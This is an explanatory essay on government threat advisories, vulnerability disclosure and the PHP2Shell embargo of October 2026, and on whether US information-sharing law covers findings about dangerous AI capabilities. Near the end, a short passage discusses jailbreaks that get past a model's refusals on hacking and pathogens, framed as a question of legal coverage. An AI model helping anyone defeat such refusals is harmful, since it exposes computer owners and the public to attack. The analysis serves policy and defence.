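# Security agency threat advisories as a way to govern the misuse of frontier AI

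## What is a threat advisory, and what can it make anyone do?

A threat advisory is a notice in which a government security agency describes a threat, usually to computer systems or the people who use them, and recommends defences. Agencies publish advisories about hacking groups, flaws in widely used software and new kinds of fraud. They write for people who can act on the information, including the engineers who run a network, the managers who pay for it and sometimes the whole public. An advisory is seldom binding, so agencies rely on readers' interest in protecting themselves.

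The same agencies now write about artificial intelligence. The document library of the US National Security Agency (NSA), *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, includes an April 2026 information sheet on adopting AI agents with care. NSA's *News & Highlights* carries a June 2026 statement by the heads of five allied countries' cybersecurity agencies on how fast AI is changing cyber risk. Advisories might therefore also help govern the misuse of the most capable AI models. Whether they suit that purpose depends on who issues them, what they contain and how far their authority reaches.

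### The agencies and their notices

Three agencies issue most threat advisories in the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises everyone else. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The FBI investigates computer crime. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) receives a few thousand complaints a day from victims and bases its public campaigns and industry alerts on these complaints.

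Britain's counterpart is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Australia, Canada and New Zealand have similar centres. These three countries, Britain and the United States form the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance whose members often sign one another's warnings. The European Union's Agency for Cybersecurity, ENISA, publishes threat reports and supports the national authorities of member states.

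These bodies' publications vary in length and audience. CISA issues alerts, which are short notices for readers who need to know about an urgent threat at once, and cybersecurity advisories, which explain the attackers' methods and the technical details of defence. A document signed by several agencies is called a joint advisory.

The FBI sends flash notices to industry or to a narrower group at risk. For example, the FBI's *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (2026) was for think tanks, academics, NGOs and other experts on North Korea. Hackers had been emailing them QR codes, which moved the victim from a guarded office computer to an unguarded phone. A public service announcement leaves out most of the technical detail. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), issued in March,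 told users of Signal and similar apps how people posing as customer support had taken over thousands of accounts. Its first piece of advice was to pause if a message feels off.

A binding directive looks much like these notices on CISA's website, but unlike them, it legally requires federal agencies to do something by a set date.

### One advisory taken apart

On 23 July 2026 the NSA and 26 other agencies from 16 countries released a joint advisory on a Russian campaign against Zimbra, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. NSA's *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra* (2026) is a typical threat advisory, though a long one.

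The advisory first identifies the actor, a group that Dutch intelligence had named LAUNDRY BEAR, and lists the other names that security companies give it. The agencies think the group works for the Russian state because it operates covertly, maintains its access and has made no known attempt to extort money. They grade their confidence as intelligence analysts do, with phrases such as "almost certainly" and "very likely".

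Most of the document describes how the attack worked. The victim only had to view the email in a vulnerable version of Zimbra's webmail, whereas an ordinary phishing email has to persuade someone to click a link or open a file. Code hidden in the email then ran in the browser and tried to copy the last 90 days of the victim's mail, the organisation's address book and the backup codes for two-factor login. It also tried to create a passcode that would let the attackers keep reading the mailbox from an outside mail program. The group had begun using the flaw by July 2025, and Zimbra's maker released a fix in November.

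An advisory then lists indicators, the technical traces that defenders can search for or block. The Zimbra advisory lists nine internet domains with their network addresses, the email accounts the group used, and digital fingerprints of the malicious messages. The agencies supply the list in a format that security software can load directly. Indicators soon go out of date. The group typically kept a server for between 7 and 60 days, and the most recent sighting in the list of servers dates from 30 March 2026, nearly four months before publication. The agencies themselves describe the list as "intended solely for historic attribution purposes".

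Even a fresh indicator needs checking before it is blocked. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) lists about 120 network addresses, which the FBI asks recipients to vet before blocking. One of the web links it lists is a genuine Salesforce page that the criminals had directed victims to over the phone. A company that blocked the page without checking would have prevented its own staff from using a legitimate function.

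Traces of the attackers' behaviour stay useful for longer than details of the servers they rent. The malicious code named its passcode "ZimbraWeb", but Zimbra's own webmail doesn't need such a passcode. An administrator who finds one can therefore be nearly sure of a break-in, even if the attackers have changed servers.

The mitigations are short by comparison. Organisations should install the repaired version. Those that cannot do so immediately should have staff read their mail in another program, and those that find a victim should cancel every passcode and make all employees change their passwords. This advice was eight months old for anyone who had updated promptly in November. The advisory was most useful to organisations that had not updated, which the group was still breaking into, and to those that needed to find out whether they had already lost something.

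The advisory is addressed to any organisation that uses Zimbra rather than to named recipients, so other bodies have to pass it on. One is WaterISAC, an information-sharing centre through which members of the water industry exchange threat data. Its *Russian State-Supported Actors Exploit Zimbra Zero-Day in Ongoing Phishing and Espionage Campaign* (2026) reached American water utilities the same afternoon, with a note on which versions were at risk. NCSC New Zealand published its own alert, *Russian state-supported cyber actors conduct phishing campaign targeting users of Zimbra* (2026), a day later.

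The Zimbra advisory mentions AI once. The agencies saw signs that the group had used AI to write the simple program that collected the stolen mail, and they took this as evidence that the group's members were not very good programmers. The advisory names no AI model or company, and none of its recommendations concerns one.

### Who may read a notice

Every page of the Zimbra advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four labels that sources use to tell recipients how widely they may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

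TLP:RED restricts information to the individuals who receive it, such as the people present at a meeting. Under TLP:AMBER, recipients may also tell colleagues and their organisation's clients what they need to know to protect themselves. TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, such as security staff across one industry, but not through public channels. TLP:CLEAR sets no limit on sharing.

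The choice between neighbouring labels can affect who gets protection. Suppose a small firm looks after the computers of forty medical clinics and learns of an attack on the software they all use. The firm may warn the clinics under TLP:AMBER, but under TLP:AMBER+STRICT it has to protect them without telling them why, unless the originator gives it permission to warn them.

These limits on sharing depend on trust. FIRST states that the protocol is not a formal classification scheme, so passing on an amber notice does not in itself break a secrecy law. The more likely penalty is to receive no more notices. Governments can also impose stricter limits. For example, some of the guidance in the NSA library is available only to people with a defence department access card.

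The standard reserves TLP:CLEAR for information that carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. An agency that publishes under that label has therefore judged that attackers will learn little from the text. If it wants to warn about something that attackers could copy, it has to use a more restrictive label, which limits who can receive the warning.

### Informing, setting a standard, binding

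A threat advisory by itself usually can't make anyone do anything. The FBI offers the information in its flash notices without any guarantee, for use at the "sole discretion of recipients". The NSA and its partners add that organisations don't have to reply.

An advisory can still have legal consequences that the issuing agency does not control, because it changes what a careful organisation ought to have known. In a similar American negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug lines did not supply radios at the time, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A Zimbra operator who loses clients' mail after July 2026 will struggle to argue that the danger was obscure.

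Regulators can explicitly link advisories to legal liability. In January 2022, after researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, the US Federal Trade Commission referred companies to CISA's guidance and threatened legal action against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. Insurers can do something similar by contract. Chubb has offered cyber policies under which the customer bears a growing share of the loss if it leaves a publicly listed flaw unrepaired for more than 45 days. In both examples, a consumer protection statute or an insurance policy created the obligation, and the public notice set the date after which a company could no longer plead ignorance. It is much less clear how often this happens and how much weight it carries in court.

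A federal statute in govinfo's *Title 44* of the US Code gives the Department of Homeland Security the power to issue binding directives. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 15-01* defines such a directive as a "compulsory direction" to departments and agencies of the federal executive branch. The White House budget director may revise or repeal a directive that departs from the director's own policies, also under Title 44. *CISA Emergency & Binding Operational Directives*, from the federal hosting service Cloud.gov, explains that emergency directives require immediate action and binding operational directives set lasting requirements.

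The tone of an order is quite unlike that of an advisory. After a state hacking group stole source code and details of flaws from F5, a maker of network equipment, CISA ordered civilian agencies on 15 October 2025 to update the main F5 products within a week and to submit a full inventory by 11:59 p.m. on 29 October. The order appears in *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts*, a collection of notices that NASCUS, an association of state credit union regulators, reposts for its members. In the same collection, CISA "strongly urges" all other organisations to fix the flaws on its known-exploited list, which covers software flaws that attackers are known to use.

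Orders also leave a record of what agencies did, whereas nobody files an inventory in response to an advisory. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA could retire ten old emergency directives at once because a review had found that agencies had done the work or that a standing directive now covered it.

The current standing order is Directive 26-04, of 10 June 2026. It ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. A flaw that rates worst on all four must be fixed within three days, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA (2026) cited AI as one reason for urgency when it announced the directive, because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

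Government contracts extend some of this compulsion to private companies, though not to those that sell nothing to the government. The directive does not apply to federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or run their systems, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026.

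| Issuer | Typical notices | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Alerts, advisories, binding and emergency directives | Federal civilian agencies, through directives only |
| NSA | Advisories, information sheets | Operators of US national security systems, under a 2022 presidential memorandum |
| FBI | Flash notices, public service announcements | Nobody, by means of a notice |
| NCSC (UK) and the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand centres | Alerts, advisories, guidance | No private firm, by means of a notice |
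| ENISA | Threat reports, guidance | Nobody; national authorities can issue binding instructions under the EU's NIS2 directive |

Private companies build the most capable AI models, and no issuer in the table can give orders to them or to the people who use their models by publishing an advisory.

### From attackers and flaws to models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes constantly, but a model that drops out of it keeps all its abilities. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and the maker cannot withdraw them afterwards.

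A dangerous capability is a model's ability to help someone cause serious harm, for example by finding exploitable flaws in software or designing pathogens. Misuse is someone's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It doesn't include accidents or damage a model does that nobody asked for.

How capable a model is and whether it has been misused are separate questions. LAUNDRY BEAR misused AI to write its mail collector, but the program was so simple that the NSA and its partners took the use of AI as a sign of weakness. A model that nobody has yet used against a victim may still be able to find flaws that no human expert has noticed, and defenders will want that ability too.

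The Zimbra advisory covered a campaign that had been running for a year and had left traces, and a software flaw that the product's maker had already fixed. An agency that learns of a dangerous capability in an AI model may have no attacker to name and no update to recommend. Can advisories, which were designed for attackers and software flaws, give anyone a useful warning about what a model can do?

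## How does a secret software flaw become a public warning?

A software flaw that no attacker has used yet raises much the same problem as a model that nobody has misused. Until a fix exists, a public warning would show attackers where to look, and defenders would have nothing to install. Security researchers and software makers deal with this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw after a fix comes out or a deadline passes.

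### From the finder to the known-exploited list

An academic, a security company or a hobbyist may find the flaw, increasingly with the help of an AI model. The finder first reports it to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor must then check whether the report is true. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes this work at PHP, a free programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. A member of the security team reads each report, tries to reproduce the fault and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Good reports contain the shortest script that triggers the fault. They also explain what an attacker would gain, a detail that determines the flaw's severity but that reporters most often skip.

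Some people who find a flaw can't reach the vendor, and some flaws affect dozens of vendors at once. In either case, a coordinator can receive the report, check and rank it, and pass it to those who can act on it. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University do this in the United States.

While the vendor writes the fix, those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret until a set date. This period is called the embargo, and many companies besides the vendor often need to be told during it. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, explains why in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The PHP project releases only source code, but most servers run copies packaged by distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, so the distributors need the repaired code in advance. Firewall companies need it too, so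 that they can block attacks on sites that are slow to update. Each additional company increases the risk of a leak.

The flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that an advisory, a scanning program and a repair note can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the catalogue with money from CISA and lets several hundred other bodies assign numbers for the products they look after. The PHP project has numbered its own flaws since 2019.

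An analyst, often the vendor's own, then scores the flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which FIRST maintains alongside the Traffic Light Protocol. The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, needs no password and doesn't need a victim to click on anything. It also rises with the damage a successful attack would do. The basic score measures only how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is.

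The vendor publishes the fix, the CVE record and an advisory together at the agreed time. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so anyone who has not updated is in more danger than before. Security agencies usually issue their own alerts at this point, with links to the vendor's advisory.

CISA adds the flaw to its known-exploited list if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and there is a clear remedy. The entry sets a deadline for federal civilian agencies to act. Many private organisations follow the list voluntarily, which measurably affects how quickly they fix flaws.

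### When the vendor does not answer

A vendor can ignore a flaw reported in private, because its customers don't know about it and so can't complain. Finders and coordinators therefore set deadlines for publication. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before releasing the details. CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor, if the vendor doesn't reply or won't agree to a reasonable schedule.

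An advisory can be useful even without a fix. It can recommend disconnecting a device or switching off the faulty feature, and a customer who learns that a vendor ignored a warning for six weeks may buy from someone else next time. But publication also helps attackers, and the customers suffer the harm. The case for a deadline depends on the assumption that attackers will eventually find the flaw anyway, if they haven't already.

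### When the finder is a government

Intelligence agencies also look for software flaws, and they can exploit the ones that nobody repairs. A flaw in a common email server may let the NSA read a foreign ministry's mail while leaving American hospitals open to the same kind of spying. The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017.

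Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, have operations to protect. Commerce, Treasury and Energy are closer to the industries that would suffer from an attack, and Homeland Security defends civilian networks. The other members are the State and Justice departments, the budget office and the Director of National Intelligence's office. The NSA runs the secretariat.

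An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it, and the other agencies have five working days to declare an interest. They then try to agree on whether to disclose it. If they can't, the board votes, and an agency that still objects can appeal to the National Security Council. The charter's criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely hostile actors are to discover the flaw and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the intelligence the flaw could yield and whether the agencies have another way to get it. It also considers the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if the secret came out. The default is to disclose, and the board must review every year any flaw it keeps secret.

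The charter leaves a large gap because agencies can keep a flaw out of the board's review if they got it under an agreement with a foreign partner or private seller that forbids disclosure. This gives sellers a reason to insist on such a term. The first public figures, for fiscal year 2023, list 39 disclosed flaws, including ten that first came before the board in earlier years. They don't include the number of flaws kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate how often the board chooses secrecy.

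GCHQ published the British equivalent in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC considers each flaw first, and harder cases go to an Equity Board that includes other government departments. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive sits above both. These bodies consider whether a repair is possible, how badly the agencies need the flaw and how much risk British users run in the meantime. Disclosure is again the default, and every flaw kept secret is reviewed at least once a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, supervises the process, but GCHQ publishes no regular count of flaws.

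In both countries, only officials take part in the decision. An official who votes to keep a flaw secret risks an enemy finding it too, and AI models have made that considerably more likely.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the two flaws known as PHP2Shell back to 2024. If a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. On a common type of server, an attacker without a password could use this to run their own commands. The second flaw involved a leftover reference to memory that had belonged to a previous request.

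A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem while fixing something else. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed fix threatened to break other people's software or allow new attacks. The security team needed consensus to decide but could not reach it, and work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Disclosure deadlines did not help, because they start when an outsider reports a flaw, and one of PHP's own developers had found this one.

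The outside report came two years later. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Another security company, Wiz, found a further way to exploit it on 24 August. PHP's developers now made the repair their top priority and finished it in ten weeks. If an intelligence agency had been keeping the flaw secret for its own use, two separate finders would have revealed it to the developers on the same day.

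By October, nearly 100 vendors were observing the embargo. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, and Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reconstructed how it failed. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected what Amazon and others saw of the attackers.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Chainguard, a supplier of packaged software, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night with an AI model | Barnes |
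| 17 October | Someone using an anonymised address tries the attack on an Amazon decoy server | Tsai |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate online with a wrong release time and a false score of 10.0; the real one is 9.2 | Constantin |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it, but copies spread | Constantin |
| 21 October, from 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts, apparently by several groups | Tsai |
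| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions | Barnes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned | Barnes |

The person who first posted the news on a forum did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard knew about it, but its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying that the flaw had been easy to find, that much was already public and that other companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that they had seen only people probing and failing. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that an embargo that ends at the first probe could never last because somebody is always probing.

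Amazon's record from 17 October supports Lorenc somewhat more than Adermann allowed. Someone outside the group had apparently learned of the flaw, or found it, four days before publication, though Amazon could not tell whether the attempt it recorded would have worked on a real system. Lorenc's point that the flaw was easy to find is harder to answer. If Chainguard needed one evening and a basic prompt, other people with the same kind of model could have found it too. But Chainguard had been told to look at PHP, which spared it most of the search. Its early release also let attackers study the repaired software for six hours while other distributors were still preparing theirs.

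Governments reacted within hours of the release. Britain's NCSC urged organisations to install the updates at once. Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reports that Finland suspended public online services and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own website. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. CISA also recommended taking systems offline if their owners could not update them immediately. Taking a public website offline is disruptive, so it makes sense only if an attack is likely and imminent.

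The wave of attacks that many expected did not come. The best public evidence of a successful attack is from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that intruders ran 35 commands on them on 24 October. Karimi warned that the decoys' configuration made the attack easier than it would be elsewhere. The Israeli company Dream reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. That would be much more serious, but it is one company's account. Two other security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then retracted the claims.

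CISA put both flaws on the known-exploited list on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. It named no victims. When Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, asked what kind of exploitation CISA had seen, a spokesperson pointed to the list's rules, which also count failed attempts. An entry therefore doesn't prove that anyone has broken in. The low threshold is sensible for setting repair deadlines, since they are meant to get flaws fixed before an attack succeeds.

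At that point owners had fixed just over 10 million of the 42 million PHP services that the scanning company Censys could see on the internet. PHP's developers no longer fix versions older than 8.2, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks that the embargo largely held and probably saved many servers, but that everyone was also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The computer scientist Steve Bagley has explained that the attack depends on reaching the same slot on a server several times in a row, and that on a busy website other visitors' requests keep getting in the way. If Bagley is right, there might have been no mass attack even without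 an embargo. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the whole response had been an overreaction. One case can't settle whether the embargo prevented a disaster, since the secrecy and the technical difficulty both helped the defenders.

PHP's developers treated a third, related flaw differently. They published it on 23 October without a fix, because it required what the Foundation called "a very unlikely combination" of settings, and recommended switching off one feature in the meantime. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they left the repair for a routine release. They were preparing it four weeks later, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Because a simple workaround was available, early publication helped defenders more than secrecy would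 have.

### More flaws than people to repair them

Developers whom the Foundation pays full time spent ten weeks concentrating on the PHP flaws. Most reports are unlikely to get that much attention. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, harmless or impossible to reproduce. Daubois blames AI tools for much of the volume. They have made reports easy to write, but ruling out a false one takes the team as long as confirming a real one. The team also uses AI, including a restricted OpenAI service that tests whether a claimed attack works and groups reports with a common cause, but a person still makes every decision. According to Lorenc, Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day.

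The largest discovery programmes produce far more than this. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its Mythos model and also used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By late May it had found roughly 23,000 possible flaws. Anthropic and the outside experts it hired had by then reported about 530 serious ones to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about one in seven. That share was bound to be low so soon after the reports went out. The model had also produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them before reporting them to maintainers.

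Money and staff make a large difference to how well a software project can handle reports of flaws. In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Few open-source projects can call on a company's engineers. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

The public catalogue of flaws is also under strain. Finders and vendors registered about 48,000 new CVEs in 2025. In April of that year, MITRE's contract to run the catalogue came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it, which alarmed defenders worldwide. Projects that rely on the code-hosting company GitHub for their CVE numbers now sometimes wait weeks for it to review their reports. PHP avoids this wait by assigning its own numbers.

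A CVE number alone is of limited use to a company with thousands of programs to look after. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products to each CVE, in a form that scanning software can read. NIST fell badly behind in early 2024. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw and gave priority to those on the known-exploited list and those in software that the federal government uses or other critical software. A flaw in a program that only a few hundred clinics use may now have a CVE number and a fix, but no analysis from NIST to help the clinics' scanners find it.

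## How do information-sharing centres work, and what law protects those who share?

A clinic or bank that can't wait for NIST's analysis can ask others in its industry what they are seeing. Criminals who succeed against one bank usually try the same method on the next, so an early report from the first victim is very useful to the others. The victim itself has less to gain from reporting, and news of a break-in can frighten its customers, lead to a lawsuit or prompt a regulator to investigate. Information-sharing centres make the exchange easier, and in the United States a 2015 law removes some of the legal risk.

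### One report from one bank

The American centres go back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. It encouraged the owners of banks, power grids, telephone networks and other critical infrastructure to design and run an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The centre would collect reports of attacks, remove whatever identified the victim, and pass the rest to industry and government. The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model, since that agency also depends on reports from institutions it doesn't run. The plan was for one centre to serve all industries, but industries built their own, and there are now more than two dozen.

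The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999. It is a non-profit with about 5,000 member firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies, in more than 70 countries. Members' annual fees, which rise with the size of the firm, pay for the centre's analysts. Centres that depend on public money are more vulnerable to funding cuts. State and local governments had free membership of their own centre for years because CISA helped to fund it. When CISA stopped on 30 September 2025, the centre began to charge, so a small town with one computer technician must now pay or lose its membership.

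Suppose an employee at a regional bank opens a fake invoice, which installs a program that steals passwords. The bank's security staff disconnect the computer. They record the program's digital fingerprint, the network address it contacted and the wording of the email, and delete the employee's name and any customer details. They upload this report to FS-ISAC, either under the bank's name or anonymously, with a Traffic Light Protocol label. Anonymity makes it easier for a bank that is worried about reporting to do so, but other members then can't contact the bank to ask what happened next.

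An analyst at the centre checks the report and compares it with others. If three more banks received the same email that week, the analyst can tell all four that someone is targeting the industry, which none of them could have worked out alone. The centre sends members a written alert and adds the indicators to a machine-readable feed. Most of these feeds describe threats in a standard format called STIX and use a companion standard, TAXII, to send the data between computers. Another bank's firewall can start blocking the address within minutes, before anyone there has read the alert, so the address is useful even if attackers will abandon it in a week.

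The bank or the centre can also send the indicators to CISA, whose free Automated Indicator Sharing service uses the same formats. CISA passes them on to other agencies and companies, without the bank's name unless the bank agrees to be named. Few companies contribute much in return. If the campaign turns out to be large, the FBI or CISA may describe it in a public advisory, which also reaches firms that belong to no centre.

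### What the 2015 sharing act protects

Banks had been sharing information in this way for sixteen years when Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Company lawyers had worried that sharing might break privacy law, give away trade secrets or look like collusion between competitors. The act addresses these concerns for two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures".

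The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping, an attacker's scouting of a network and the harm an incident caused. The last item on the list is "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", as long as no other law forbids disclosing it. This definition is much broader than the network addresses and fingerprints at the end of an advisory. For example, a written account of how the fake invoice fooled the bank's employee would qualify.

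A defensive measure is anything applied to a computer system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, such as a firewall rule or a software patch. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent, so a company can't claim the act's protection for hacking back at an attacker.

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing either kind of information to protect computer systems. Competitors can exchange the information for this purpose without violating antitrust law, although the act doesn't protect price-fixing or organising a boycott. Agencies must withhold the information when someone requests it under public-records laws, and sharing it doesn't waive the company's trade-secret protection or legal privileges. Regulators can't use a submission to punish the company's lawful activities, but they may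 use it to write cybersecurity rules.

The act protects the bank only from lawsuits over telling other people about the attack. A customer can still sue over the stolen passwords and argue that the bank's security was poor.

To qualify for the protection, a company must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing. If it shares electronically with the federal government, it normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be immune from lawsuits. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a company's dealings with its own regulator. Homeland Security must automatically pass each submission to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The president may set up a second system at another agency, but not at the Defense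 Department or the NSA. Companies therefore submit their data to a civilian department, although the military can receive it moments later.

Sharing under the act is voluntary. The government can't use the act to demand information or to make a contract conditional on sharing it. The act also doesn't require anyone to respond to an indicator that someone else has shared. A bank that ignores another bank's warning hasn't broken this law, although a court could presumably still find it negligent, as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* found the owners of tugs without radios.

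### Would a dangerous capability count?

Suppose an AI developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can write working attacks on common software and design a dangerous pathogen. The developer wants to tell its competitors and the government. The act protects the developer only if the information fits one of the two definitions and is shared to protect computer systems or the data on them.

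| What the developer shares | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that the model found in an email server | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| The attack the model wrote for that flaw | Yes | It is a method of exploitation |
| A filter that recognises the attack | Yes | It is a defensive measure |
| Records of hackers using the model against a company | Mostly | They describe an attack, but unrelated personal details must come out |
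| A score for how often the model writes working attacks | Doubtful | It describes the model rather than a particular flaw or attack |
| A test result showing that the model can design a pathogen | No | The danger is to people, not computer systems |

The model's test score is the hardest case. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system, and a model that has only been tested in a laboratory has not acted against anyone, so the more natural reading seems to be that the score is not covered. A lawyer could still argue that it falls under the catch-all at the end of the list, since it helps defenders anticipate the kinds of attacks they may face. The act does cover reports on particular flaws, so the developer could attach the score to one, but the score might still be unprotected, and it is the part of the report that matters most to a government trying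 to judge the model.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse, raise a similar problem. The act covers methods of defeating a "security control", meaning a safeguard for computer systems and their data. A model's refusal to write attack code is arguably a security control, because it protects other people's computers, but its refusal to help with pathogens is not. If the same jailbreak gets past both refusals, the act may protect the developer for sharing the hacking transcript but not the biological one.

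The act allows officials to use shared indicators to prevent a specific threat of death, including an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. This provision covers only what officials do with information that already qualifies under the act, so it does not extend the act to the pathogen result. If hackers stole a pathogen's design from a laboratory, the laboratory could report the break-in and officials could use that report to stop an attack, but a developer whose own model produced the design has no break-in to report.

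The developer may still tell the government about the pathogen result, because sharing outside the act isn't illegal in itself. But to keep the result confidential, it would have to rely on public-records law's separate exemptions for trade secrets and classified information, and on whatever confidentiality agreement it could negotiate. Antitrust law would be a bigger worry if several developers compared such results and then agreed to hold back their models. The act wouldn't protect that agreement even if the results were about hacking, because it covers the exchange of information and help with defence, not a joint decision about what to sell.

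Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, is more optimistic about the act's current wording. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that it covers much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add definitions for things such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training a rival on its answers. The act may also fail to cover some of these attacks, because it excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, and a person who distils a model through ordinary paid accounts may have done only that.

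### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 sharing act had a ten-year term and expired on 30 September 2025, just before the federal government shut down. A temporary funding law revived it in November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, then Congress renewed it until the end of September. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts only these two gaps. In early September, Congress passed another temporary funding law that extended the act to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

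Companies keep their protection for whatever they shared while the act was in force. A lapse affects only new sharing, but it can delay warnings during an attack, because a company's lawyers have to check whether the act is in force before its engineers can warn anyone.

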